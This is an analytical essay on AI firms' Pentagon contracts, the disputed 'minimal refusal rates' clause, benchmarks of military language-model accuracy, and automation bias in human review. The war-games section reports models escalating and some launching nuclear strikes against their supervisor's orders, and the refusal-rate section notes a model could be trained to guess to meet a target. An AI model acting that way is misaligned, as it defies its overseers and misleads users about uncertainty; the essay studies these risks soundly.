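On March 2, OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance. The original clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new one bars intentional domestic surveillance, including deliberately tracking Americans through commercially acquired data. The provision on commercial data is a real addition because the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant. Amodei (2026) had complained about this a few days earlier in *Statement from Dario Amodei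 on our discussions with the Department of War*.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for dispute. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the qualification was a "get out of jail free card". US surveillance law also separates intentional from incidental collection, so the wording isn't necessarily meant to mislead, but agencies can collect a lot of Americans' data incidentally.

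OpenAI added that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. The new contract language that OpenAI quoted doesn't contain this promise. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he didn't believe it was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

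#### Technical controls and staff

OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment as well as contract terms. Its models run on remote servers that the military reaches over a network, and the company does not install them on drones or other devices. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is convincing for a drone that must keep working after it loses its radio link, but a model on a server could still choose targets and send them to weapons over a network. OpenAI's other controls would have to prevent that use.

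OpenAI also keeps control of its classifiers, programs that check requests or answers for forbidden uses. This control gives more protection than a written promise because OpenAI can detect and block some violations itself. But a classifier may lack the information needed to judge a request. A request to list one person's movements can look the same whether that person is a foreign spy or an American protester, so OpenAI's statement that it is "confident" mass surveillance "cannot happen" is too strong.

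OpenAI's cleared engineers help the government use the system, and the company describes its cleared safety researchers as "in the loop". Contract papers obtained by The Intercept confirm that the engineers can work with combatant commands, which run US military operations. The government redacted the papers' entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements. Engineers working alongside analysts might notice wrong answers as well as forbidden uses, but in its public account, OpenAI doesn't commit them to measuring errors.

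### Google, xAI and Meta

The other developers have said less in public. Google described its offer to the Pentagon in 2025 as "agile, proven technology", according to The Intercept. The quoted statement has no details of what the technology had been proven to do. Neither Google nor xAI answered DefenseScoop's questions about their contracts that year.

*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that both companies later accepted "all lawful uses" and removed some restrictions built into their models. OpenAI, by contrast, planned to offer unclassified users the ordinary ChatGPT with its standard guardrails. If this is right, it supports OpenAI's complaint that some competitors had loosened their safeguards. Removing restrictions doesn't make the competitors' models less accurate, and staff whose legitimate requests are no longer refused may find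 them more useful.

Meta was not among the four contractors, but in November 2024 it made its Llama models available to US defence agencies. Customers can download Llama and run it themselves, so Meta can't operate classifiers of the kind OpenAI describes. The only safeguards are then the model's training and Meta's usage terms, unless the customer adds its own.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

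The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document, P00003, that the government had released in September after a lawsuit. The document required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

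OpenAI denies ever accepting the phrase. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it.

The Pentagon's account kept changing. The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none it received were marked as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft, promised a full explanation and stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that it "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.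 The February 27 agreement has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted the text beneath it.

These papers show that the Pentagon wanted the clause, which OpenAI's own account confirms, but they don't show that OpenAI agreed to it. The February 6 signature counts against the company, but the two sides could have revised a draft without changing its number. OpenAI's denial is also specific enough that a signed contract could disprove it, so lying would be risky. The final text would settle the matter, but neither side had released it when The Intercept published its report. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

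#### What a low refusal rate would mean

Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant little or no safeguards, but it could also mean fewer mistaken refusals. The public version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes, which is sensible for the public but makes it useless to staff who do that job lawfully. Anthropic openly advertised that Claude Gov refuses less often. The clause wouldn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards, because a model could refuse very little while separate classifiers blocked forbidden requests. The definition doesn't specify which requests the model should stop refusing, so we can't tell from it whether Khlaaf's reading is right.

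None of these readings would make the model's answers more accurate, and a low refusal rate could make them worse. When OpenAI tested Claude for hallucinations, it counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined because it was unsure. If the Pentagon counted the same way, a developer could meet the target by training its model to guess. The cautious model in the invented example would then have to answer the 70 questions it had declined, which are probably the ones it knows least about. A military user needs a model that follows legitimate orders and still admits when it doesn't know, but a single refusal rate doesn't separate refusals of legitimate orders from admissions of uncertainty.

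The Pentagon may have understood this. The heading in the contract is "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement", and the redacted text could include accuracy requirements.

### Have developers used the frameworks to reassure buyers?

The public statements mostly don't support a charge that developers present their safety frameworks to military buyers as proof that the models are fit for use. Anthropic did not mention its Responsible Scaling Policy when it announced the Pentagon contract or in the parts of its reply that DefenseScoop published. OpenAI defended its classified agreement at length without mentioning its Preparedness Framework.

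The frameworks do have an indirect role in these assurances. Anthropic also uses the safety testing it cited for Claude Gov to help decide which protections a model needs under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In January 2025, it named the policy among the work its ISO certificate builds on, and said it hoped the certificate would give "further assurance to our partners and the public". An Anthropic official later cited the certificate when a reporter asked about military vetting. But a buyer would have to read several documents to trace either assurance back to the policy.

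There is better evidence that developers use general talk of safety to reassure buyers. Anthropic gave safety testing as a reason why Claude was "uniquely suited" to national security work, which invited customers to infer that the model was fit for the job. OpenAI's defence of its agreement is less open to this criticism, because the company mainly claimed to prevent forbidden uses. Amodei wrote more frankly about the limits of performance than either company did in its announcement, saying that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

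Some military buyers have also made claims about performance. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT would deliver "reliable capabilities to the joint force", according to MeriTalk. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that the product reached the Pentagon's unclassified platform only in August, after months of security testing. Security tests check how well a system protects data and resists attack, but do not necessarily measure how often its answers are right.

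US Africa Command also claimed that the OpenAI tools it was buying would improve accuracy. In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf called this claim "extremely alarming" because such tools "consistently fabricate outputs". She didn't give an error rate for the data processing the command intended to do. It is also unclear whether the officials' confidence came from a developer's safety claims, a sales presentation or their own trials.

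The officials may have seen better evidence in private. Under the 2025 contracts, all four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models' performance, and Anthropic said it would exchange "performance data" with the department. Those briefings could contain error rates on real military tasks, or only general benchmark scores like the MASK ranking.

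## Are the models accurate enough for military work?

In a statement about AI companies' negotiations with the Pentagon, Khlaaf wrote that generative AI models fabricate outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", and are unlikely to solve tasks outside their training data. If half of a model's summaries were wrong, nobody could responsibly use it to choose targets. But accuracy depends on the task, and Khlaaf doesn't give a task or a source for the 50% in the statement.

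### Where the 50% comes from

Khlaaf used the same number in a television interview on March 18, 2026, Amanpour and Company's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare*. She said that an investigation two years earlier had found Maven's accuracy to be as low as 30% in some situations, and that the average for "these models" was as low as 50%. She didn't name the investigation, and "these models" could mean the software in Maven or AI models in general.

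Khlaaf was probably talking about software that recognises objects in images. Maven was best known for that in early 2024, and Anthropic didn't announce that its models were on classified networks until June of that year. Her other example in the interview was also a vision model, an Air Force targeting program that users believed was 90% accurate but was only 25% accurate in practice. If this reading is right, the 50% figure doesn't measure how often Claude or ChatGPT gets a summary wrong.

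Khlaaf also compared 50% accuracy to flipping a coin, but that comparison only holds for questions with two equally likely answers. Software choosing among 20 equally common kinds of vehicle would be right 5% of the time by guessing. An accuracy of 50% would be far better than chance, though the software might still be useless for choosing targets.

In the same interview she said that research had shown commercial general-purpose models to be much less accurate than purpose-built military ones, again without naming a study. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, offer limited support for this claim. Their team, which includes staff of the South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems, further trained a small open model on US military doctrine and ten years of defence news, and they report that it got better at answering questions about defence. This suggests that training on military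 material helps a small model, but it doesn't show that a small military model is more accurate than the much larger commercial ones the Pentagon has bought.

### A test of staff work

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) provides a more relevant measurement. It tested 20 models on mission analysis, the stage of US military planning in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The models include recent ones from all four companies that signed Pentagon contracts in 2025. Most of the team works at Scale AI.

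Each model received ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis, including intelligence summaries, orders, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. In one crisis, the United States has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians. The model then had to write a brief of no more than 3,000 words. Planning experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten crises, and another language model, GPT-5.6, graded the briefs against them.

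The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the requirements right. The models' combined results depended heavily on how much they had to work out for themselves.

| What the brief had to contain | Share of requirements met |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58.1% |
| A conclusion drawn from several documents | 49.0% |
| A judgment that no document states | 33.4% |

Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, so the ranking might favour Meta's model. A grader from Google ranked the models in almost the same order, which makes this less likely. The differences between models ranked next to each other are too small to mean much.

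These numbers mainly measure whether a brief is complete, so they are weaker support for Khlaaf's 50% than they appear to be. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the unmet requirements by type of failure and found that 60% were omissions. Only 1.6% involved incorrect or unsupported statements, although the sorting relied on keywords and left 28% unclassified. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments and Claude Opus 5 wrote "willing regional partners". That is true, but a planner who needs to know which governments to call would have to go back to the documents.

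The benchmark also lists specific mistakes that a brief should avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The briefs contained three to five of these on average, about two of them critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, at 3.1 per brief, even though several other models covered more of what the planners wanted. For targeting, these mistakes are more worrying than the omissions, because a reader has no reason to look for a fact that the brief already seems to contain.

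GPT-5.6 may have counted too many critical mistakes. Four military planners graded a sample of the same items, and a majority of them agreed on 22 verdicts about critical mistakes. Under the scoring rule, the planners' verdicts meant that the mistake was present in 2 of those 22 cases, while GPT-5.6's meant that it was present in 10. The rule was confusing because "pass" meant that the brief had made the mistake, and the team later corrected 13 items whose wording was reversed. The real rate of critical mistakes is therefore quite uncertain.

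Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't ask human planners to write briefs, because each would have taken a planning team a week or more. We therefore can't tell whether 62% is better or worse than human planners would score. The word limit also lowered the models' scores. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078 on a scale that gives more weight to the important requirements and on which a perfect brief scores 1.

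#### Can the models handle unfamiliar problems?

Khlaaf and West make the claim about training data in more absolute terms than Khlaaf does in her later statement. They write that the neural networks behind these models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", meaning tasks unlike the examples the networks learned from. If that were literally true, it would rule out using the models for much military work, since enemies try to do things nobody expects.

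The MA-Bench results contradict the literal claim that models can only reproduce what they have memorised. The crisis documents had never been on the public internet, so no model could have memorised them, yet the models supplied a third of the judgments that no document contained. However, their training data included plenty of US military doctrine, so the type of task was familiar even though the situation was new. The results fit well with a milder claim that models become less dependable the more they have to infer, which is probably true of people too.

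War is also unfamiliar because information is often missing. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) deleted between 20% and 80% of the sentences in their battlefield scenarios and report that the models' performance fell catastrophically. But an officer who lost four-fifths of a report would also do badly. A more useful test would check whether the model reports that it has too little information.

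### Knowing the rules and applying them

Models do much better when they only have to recognise a rule. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin et al., 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 tied for first with 95.4%, and the weakest model, Mistral 7B, scored 81.1%. Random guessing among three options would get about a third right.

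One question describes an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians and asks what limits the attack. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and one of the wrong answers is that civilians have no protection at all. A model can pick the correct answer without being able to estimate how many civilians are in a building or what destroying it would achieve. The test was also too easy to separate good models from better ones. Most of the models tested were old or small, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still scored higher than GPT-5 mini.

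Li and colleagues tried to test the harder skill by asking nine models what to do in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Other models judged the answers using checklists written by military lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the decisions where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop complied in only 31% to 38.5%. When the team compressed one of these to save memory, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. That would matter for a drone or a soldier's tablet, which can't run a large model.

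There are reasons to distrust the exact percentages. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro were two of the three judges, so they helped grade themselves. Li and colleagues date all their tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.4 until March. Oddly, the nine models also rank in exactly the same order for tactical quality in all eleven categories of scenario, including one with only 12 scenarios. Large models plausibly comply with the law more reliably than very small ones, but I would not rely on the difference between 92% and 88.5%.

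### War games

War games are the best-known experiments on military language models, and they test how the models tend to act more than how accurate they are. In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight countries during a 14-day crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that each leader chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game.

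*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and o1. Some of those launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

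All of these models are now out of date. They also played heads of state in the games, whereas in Maven, Claude reportedly provided information to military staff. Nobody knows the correct move in an invented nuclear crisis, so the escalation rate does not measure how often the models were wrong. Still, the experiments show that accurate summaries would not be enough if a commander also asked the model what to do next.

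The results depend a lot on the setup. In another study covered by *Managing Escalation*, Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States. More recently, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) credited frontier models with "sophisticated reasoning" in simulated nuclear crises, though such reasoning can still lead to terrible advice.

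### Arabic messages

Transcription and translation errors are especially important for a targeting cell that reads intercepted messages. Khlaaf and West write that foundation models are notably inaccurate in languages other than English, "especially for Arabic", and that Israel has used such models on intercepted communications in Gaza. They cite a 2025 Associated Press investigation that reported faulty transcriptions and translations there.

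Their evidence on accuracy in Arabic is weak. They cite two papers by Tarek Naous and colleagues which, judging by their titles, are both about cultural bias. A model with a Western bias might misread an Arabic conversation, but a measure of bias doesn't show how many words the model gets wrong. The reports from Gaza are more direct evidence that such errors happen in war, but they don't show how often.

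None of the four benchmarks above would help, because they all start from written text and don't test translation. An army would need recordings in the dialects it hears, with the usual noise and slang, and transcripts that several fluent speakers have agreed on. It would also have to separately count dangerous errors, such as a missing "not".

### From a test score to a failure rate

If a model scored 95% on a good military benchmark, it could still fail more or less often than one time in 20 when soldiers use it.

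A benchmark average depends on the mix of questions, which will be different in a real job. In MA-Bench, the models met 72% of the requirements about limits on the operation but only 31% of those about what the commander still needs to find out. A staff that used a model only for the second task would badly overestimate its accuracy if they relied on the overall score. Accuracy can also fall when conditions change, which may be why the Air Force program went from a supposed 90% to 25%.

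Benchmarks also tend to count a misspelt name and a wrong street as equal errors. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), a policy note by Vincent Boulanin for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, called generative AI "immature and brittle" but accepted that its limits may not matter much for some military uses.

#### How many tests would be enough?

A perfect test score only puts an upper limit on a model's likely failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. For large n, the highest failure rate they can't rule out is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

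| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that could still be true |
|---|---|
| 10 (the number of crises in MA-Bench) | up to 26% |
| 136 (the number of scenarios in WARBENCH) | up to 2.2% |
| 519 (the number of questions in ARMOR 2025) | up to 0.58% |
| 3,000 | up to 0.1% |
| 30,000 | up to 0.01% |

To show that a model is 99.99% reliable, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials with one failure. At ten minutes per check, 30,000 trials would take one person roughly two and a half years. The 99.99% figure is the border between the top two safety integrity levels, which apply to protective functions. Nobody has set it as the requirement for a language model, and many jobs would need much less. But anyone who claims 99.99% should be able to point to evidence on this scale.

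The calculation makes several assumptions, all generous to the model. One is that the trials are independent. Running one crisis 3,000 times is not the same as running 3,000 different crises, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues base their margins of error on the ten crises, not their hundreds of briefs. Another is that the graders notice every failure, which is doubtful when military planners themselves disagree about what counts as one. The four planners split evenly on 26 of the 190 verdicts in the MA-Bench sample.

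The trials must also resemble real use, and the system must stay the same afterwards. Even a trial with 30,000 ordinary messages gives little evidence of how the system will handle messages that an enemy has written to cause a mistake.

#### Errors in a chain

Khlaaf and West warn that errors build up over the several steps of targeting. One of their examples is an Israeli algorithm that estimated how many civilians were in an area from the number of phones near cell towers. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. If another system had already picked the wrong house, an undercount could then make the strike look acceptable.

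Suppose software transcribes a message, translates it, summarises it, matches the speaker to a known person and works out a location. If each of these five steps is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five will be right 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time. Nearly a quarter of the messages would come out wrong.

Errors in the five steps are rarely fully independent, but this matters less than one might expect. If no two steps ever failed on the same message, the chain would be right 75% of the time, only slightly less often than if the errors were independent. If all five always failed on the same messages, perhaps the noisiest recordings, the chain would be right 95% of the time. The real figure would lie between the two, though it could be higher because some errors are harmless and a later step may correct an earlier one.

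Checks between the steps change the result much more.

| Arrangement, with each step right 95% of the time and independent errors | Messages right at the end |
|---|---|
| No checks | 77% |
| A check after each step that corrects 20% of the errors | 82% |
| A check after each step that corrects 80% of the errors | 95% |
| One check at the end that corrects 80% of the wrong results | 95% |

In theory, the single check at the end works as well as the five separate ones, but it is much harder to carry out. Someone who sees only a name and a location can't tell that the software misheard the recording, so the checker would have to go back to the recording itself. People also tend to trust what software tells them, which would lower the share of errors they catch. Compounding errors are a good reason to demand a test of the whole chain. But nobody has published the accuracy of the steps in any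 chain the Pentagon uses, so the argument doesn't show that any of them is only 77% accurate.

### The human analyst

Defenders of military AI reply that the models should be compared with the people who do this work now. The strike on an Iranian girls' school in February 2026 lends this reply some support. Many people suspected AI, but according to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, later reporting pointed to outdated intelligence as the likely cause. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, benvanroo asks whether an AI model might prevent the next such strike.

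A language model could compare an old target file with recent satellite images and flag that a military building has become a school. It could also repeat the outdated information in confident prose. The essay says a language model adds 5% to 8% to the accuracy of targeting in Maven, but this is one person's estimate, not a measurement.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* likewise suggests that AI could make target vetting faster and more accurate. It describes software that Palantir showed at a trade event, but a supplier's demonstration is weak evidence. The article also quotes Deptula, who blames slow and restrictive approval for a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Whatever one thinks of that case, human caution also has drawbacks, and a fair comparison would have to count them.

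Khlaaf and West refuse to use human performance as a threshold, partly because nobody in the past judged reactors by comparing them with people, since people couldn't do a reactor's job. In their view, safety depends on the harm a system causes when it fails, even if the system was built to replace a person. But if the analysts make more dangerous mistakes than the model would, refusing to use the model also leads to deaths.

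Comparing the model with the analysts would take far fewer test messages than proving 99.99% reliability. If analysts put 5% of locations in the wrong place and a model did so half as often, testers who gave about 900 messages to each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Pentagon has the messages and the analysts, so it could run such a test quickly and may already have done so.

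A lower error rate might still lead to more mistakes if the model makes it possible to strike more targets. For example, analysts who get 5% of 100 targets wrong make five mistakes, while a model that gets 2% of 1,000 wrong makes 20. CIGI reports that US forces have already operated at this scale, striking about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

#### Are machine errors different?

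Khlaaf and West's other objection, that AI fails in its own, less predictable ways, has some merit. A linguist who can't make out a word can mark it as unclear, whereas a model may fill the gap with a plausible guess. But the most common failure in MA-Bench was leaving things out, which human staffs also do. Without human briefs on the same crises, nobody can say how much AI and human failures differ.

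Machine errors may also be correlated, so that many happen together. If 100 units hear the same new code word, and each has its own analyst with a 1% chance of misreading it, about one unit will get it wrong. If all 100 rely on the same answer from one model with the same error rate, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets it wrong and a 1% chance that everybody does. The average number of errors is the same, but an army can recover from one confused unit much more easily than from 100. An enemy who discovered the model's error could also use it against all the units at once. On the other hand, one correction to the model would fix the error everywhere, whereas correcting one analyst would not correct the others.

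Correlated errors also make it less useful to have a second model check the first. If each misses 5% of dangerous errors independently, both will miss only 0.25%. If the second model repeats half of the first one's misses, both will miss 2.5%, which is ten times as many. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so some overlap seems likely. In MA-Bench, every model did worst on the judgments it had to infer, though they may not all have missed the same ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have published the verdict on every requirement for every brief, so someone could now count the shared misses.

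## Does a human decision-maker make an unreliable model acceptable?

Anthropic relies on people to deal with Claude's mistakes. The company won't let the model choose and attack targets on its own, but it accepts military use for analysis and planning, where a person makes the decision. Khlaaf replies that the person often just approves what the machine proposes, so the arrangement is hardly safer than an autonomous weapon. Who is right depends on how many errors the person catches, and neither has given a figure for that.

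### What Anthropic permits

On February 26, 2026, the day before the talks with the Pentagon collapsed, Amodei said Claude should be kept out of fully autonomous weapons because current models aren't reliable enough and such weapons can't be trusted to show the critical judgment of trained troops. But he wrote that these weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work on making the models more reliable. Fortune (2026) reports that he told an interviewer the technical problem was the "basic unpredictability" of today's models.

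Amodei's statement listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations as work Claude already did for the military. It also called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. A week later, with the war against Iran under way, Amodei (2026) offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying the models at nominal cost so that troops wouldn't lose important tools during major combat operations.

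He also wrote there that no private company should take part in operational decisions. Those decisions include how long an officer has to check a target and which sources the officer can consult. Anthropic therefore depends on human review to make Claude's errors tolerable while disclaiming any part in deciding how good that review is. It could ask for minimum standards of review in a contract, as it asked for its two prohibitions, but its public statements on the dispute don't mention any.

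### Khlaaf's argument from consistency

Khlaaf calls the difference between decision support and autonomous weapons a "superficial distinction in practice". Her argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic admits that its models make too many mistakes to select and attack targets without a person.
2. In decision support, the same models make the same mistakes, and a person reviews what they recommend.
3. The person catches few of the mistakes.
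4. Almost as many mistakes therefore end in strikes, so the models are too unreliable for decision support as well.

Khlaaf's conclusion depends on the third step, but she gives no figure for it. In her written statement, she says automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy deserves, is "likely" to affect the reviewer. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she went further and described a person who, under the time pressures of war, "is just approving decisions by an AI". If that description is accurate, the third step is true, but automation bias alone doesn't establish it, because a reviewer can have this bias and still catch most errors.

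The second step holds only for some uses. If Claude ranks targets, its mistakes resemble those of a weapon that selects its own targets. Summarising a report on fuel stocks is a different task with its own error rate, and a mistake there is much less likely to kill anyone. The argument therefore applies to target recommendations but not to everything on Amodei's list.

Even when no one reviews the output, whether a system is reliable enough also depends on its task. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. Software that recognises an incoming missile might be reliable enough to act alone, while a language model that proposes houses to bomb might be unacceptable even with a careful reviewer.

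Other critics share Khlaaf's doubt about human reviewers. Villar (2026) objects in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* that Anthropic's position seems to treat the mere presence of a person as the central safeguard. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

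Khlaaf goes further and accuses Anthropic of "safety theater", a display of caution that distracts from the inaccuracy of the models already in use. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives her some support. It says that, to the best of the company's knowledge, its two prohibitions had not affected "a single government mission". So the ban on autonomous weapons did nothing about the errors Claude might already be making in targeting, though it could still prevent a later use. Khlaaf's charge describes what the ban left untouched, but it is much less convincing as an account of Anthropic's motives, since the company gave up the Pentagon's business and went to court over the ban.

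### How good would the review have to be?

Suppose a model makes 1,000 target recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors let 40 through, and reviewers who catch 90% let 10 through.

If a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, then *e*(1 − *c*) of the recommendations are wrong and approved. Let *t* be the highest such share the military will tolerate. A model working alone must have an error rate of at most *t*, but with reviewers its error rate can be as high as *t*/(1 − *c*).

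| Errors that reviewers catch | Wrong recommendations approved, out of 100 | Highest error rate allowed, compared with a model working alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | The same |
| 20% | 80 | 1.25 times as high |
| 60% | 40 | 2.5 times as high |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times as high |

If the limit is one wrong approval per 100 recommendations, a model that is wrong 2% of the time is too unreliable to work alone. Reviewers who catch 60% of its errors would reduce wrong approvals to 0.8% of recommendations, which is within the limit. A model that is wrong 10% of the time would exceed the limit with those reviewers and only just meet it with reviewers who catch 90% of its errors.

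Anthropic can therefore hold both views without contradiction if Claude's error rate is only somewhat too high and the reviewers are good. It calls the models "not reliable enough" without saying how far they fall short. Khlaaf's conclusion follows if reviewers catch almost nothing, or if the model makes so many errors that even good reviewers would approve too many wrong targets. If half of all recommendations were wrong, reviewers who caught 90% of the errors would still approve 50 wrong targets in every 1,000 recommendations. She could then reach her conclusion without Anthropic's admission, but her 50% figure doesn't appear to be a measurement of Claude.

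If the reviewers also reject 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, the military loses 45 valid targets, some of which might be missile launchers about to fire.

### Experiments on automation bias

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

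| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Because the robot disagreed at random, the laboratory figures can be used to estimate roughly how often people caught its errors. When the robot contradicted people who had been right, they kept their answer about 47% of the time. The same calculation gives about 30% for the online experiment, but that experiment's figures don't fit together well. They imply that people abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones, whereas Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite.

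The participants weren't soldiers, and the team did not intend the task to model real targeting procedures. Participants also had to rely on memory once the images were gone, whereas an analyst can reopen a satellite image. Those who gave in to the robot had been less confident to begin with. On the other hand, these participants committed to an answer before they heard the robot, and an analyst who sees the machine's recommendation first may find it harder to form an independent view.

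Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested people closer to the military. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, that was described as coming from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and they could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education, taken from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn had used for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

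The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The rates are 14% and 23% in the paper's tables but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text, with no obvious explanation for the difference. Even at 14%, the cadets resisted most bad advice. If half of the advice was wrong, as the design suggests, they followed at most 28% of the wrong advice, assuming that every change they made was a mistake.

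Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that military education and exposure to AI help people judge when to trust it. But their results could also be explained by the cadets being better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who can hardly do a task have good reason to take advice. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds hid parts of the aircraft as well.

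Both groups were most likely to change their answers when the advice came from an algorithm described as thoroughly tested, though for the public the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. If officers behave the same way, a supplier's assurances about testing could lead them to check the advice less.

A better model could have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new version of the model halves the wrong recommendations from 100 to 50. If reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, they approve 40 wrong targets, the same number as before. An army can't assume that the old catch rate applies to a new model, although this doesn't mean that worse models are safer.

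People are more sceptical when the advice is about morals. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, none of the participants who heard from a robot mentioned following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This is some evidence that people don't always defer to machines, but it relies on participants' own accounts of their reasons. Someone who distrusts a machine's moral advice may also still accept the map coordinates it gives.

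If the model is only slightly too unreliable to work alone, Khlaaf's argument would hold only if the catch rate were close to zero. These experiments don't support a rate that low, but they also don't give Anthropic any reason to assume 90%.

### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Military crews have trusted automated systems with fatal results. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the process was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software.

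According to the board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Most alarms would have been false even though the software classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, so a crew that knew only that accuracy figure would trust each alarm far too much.

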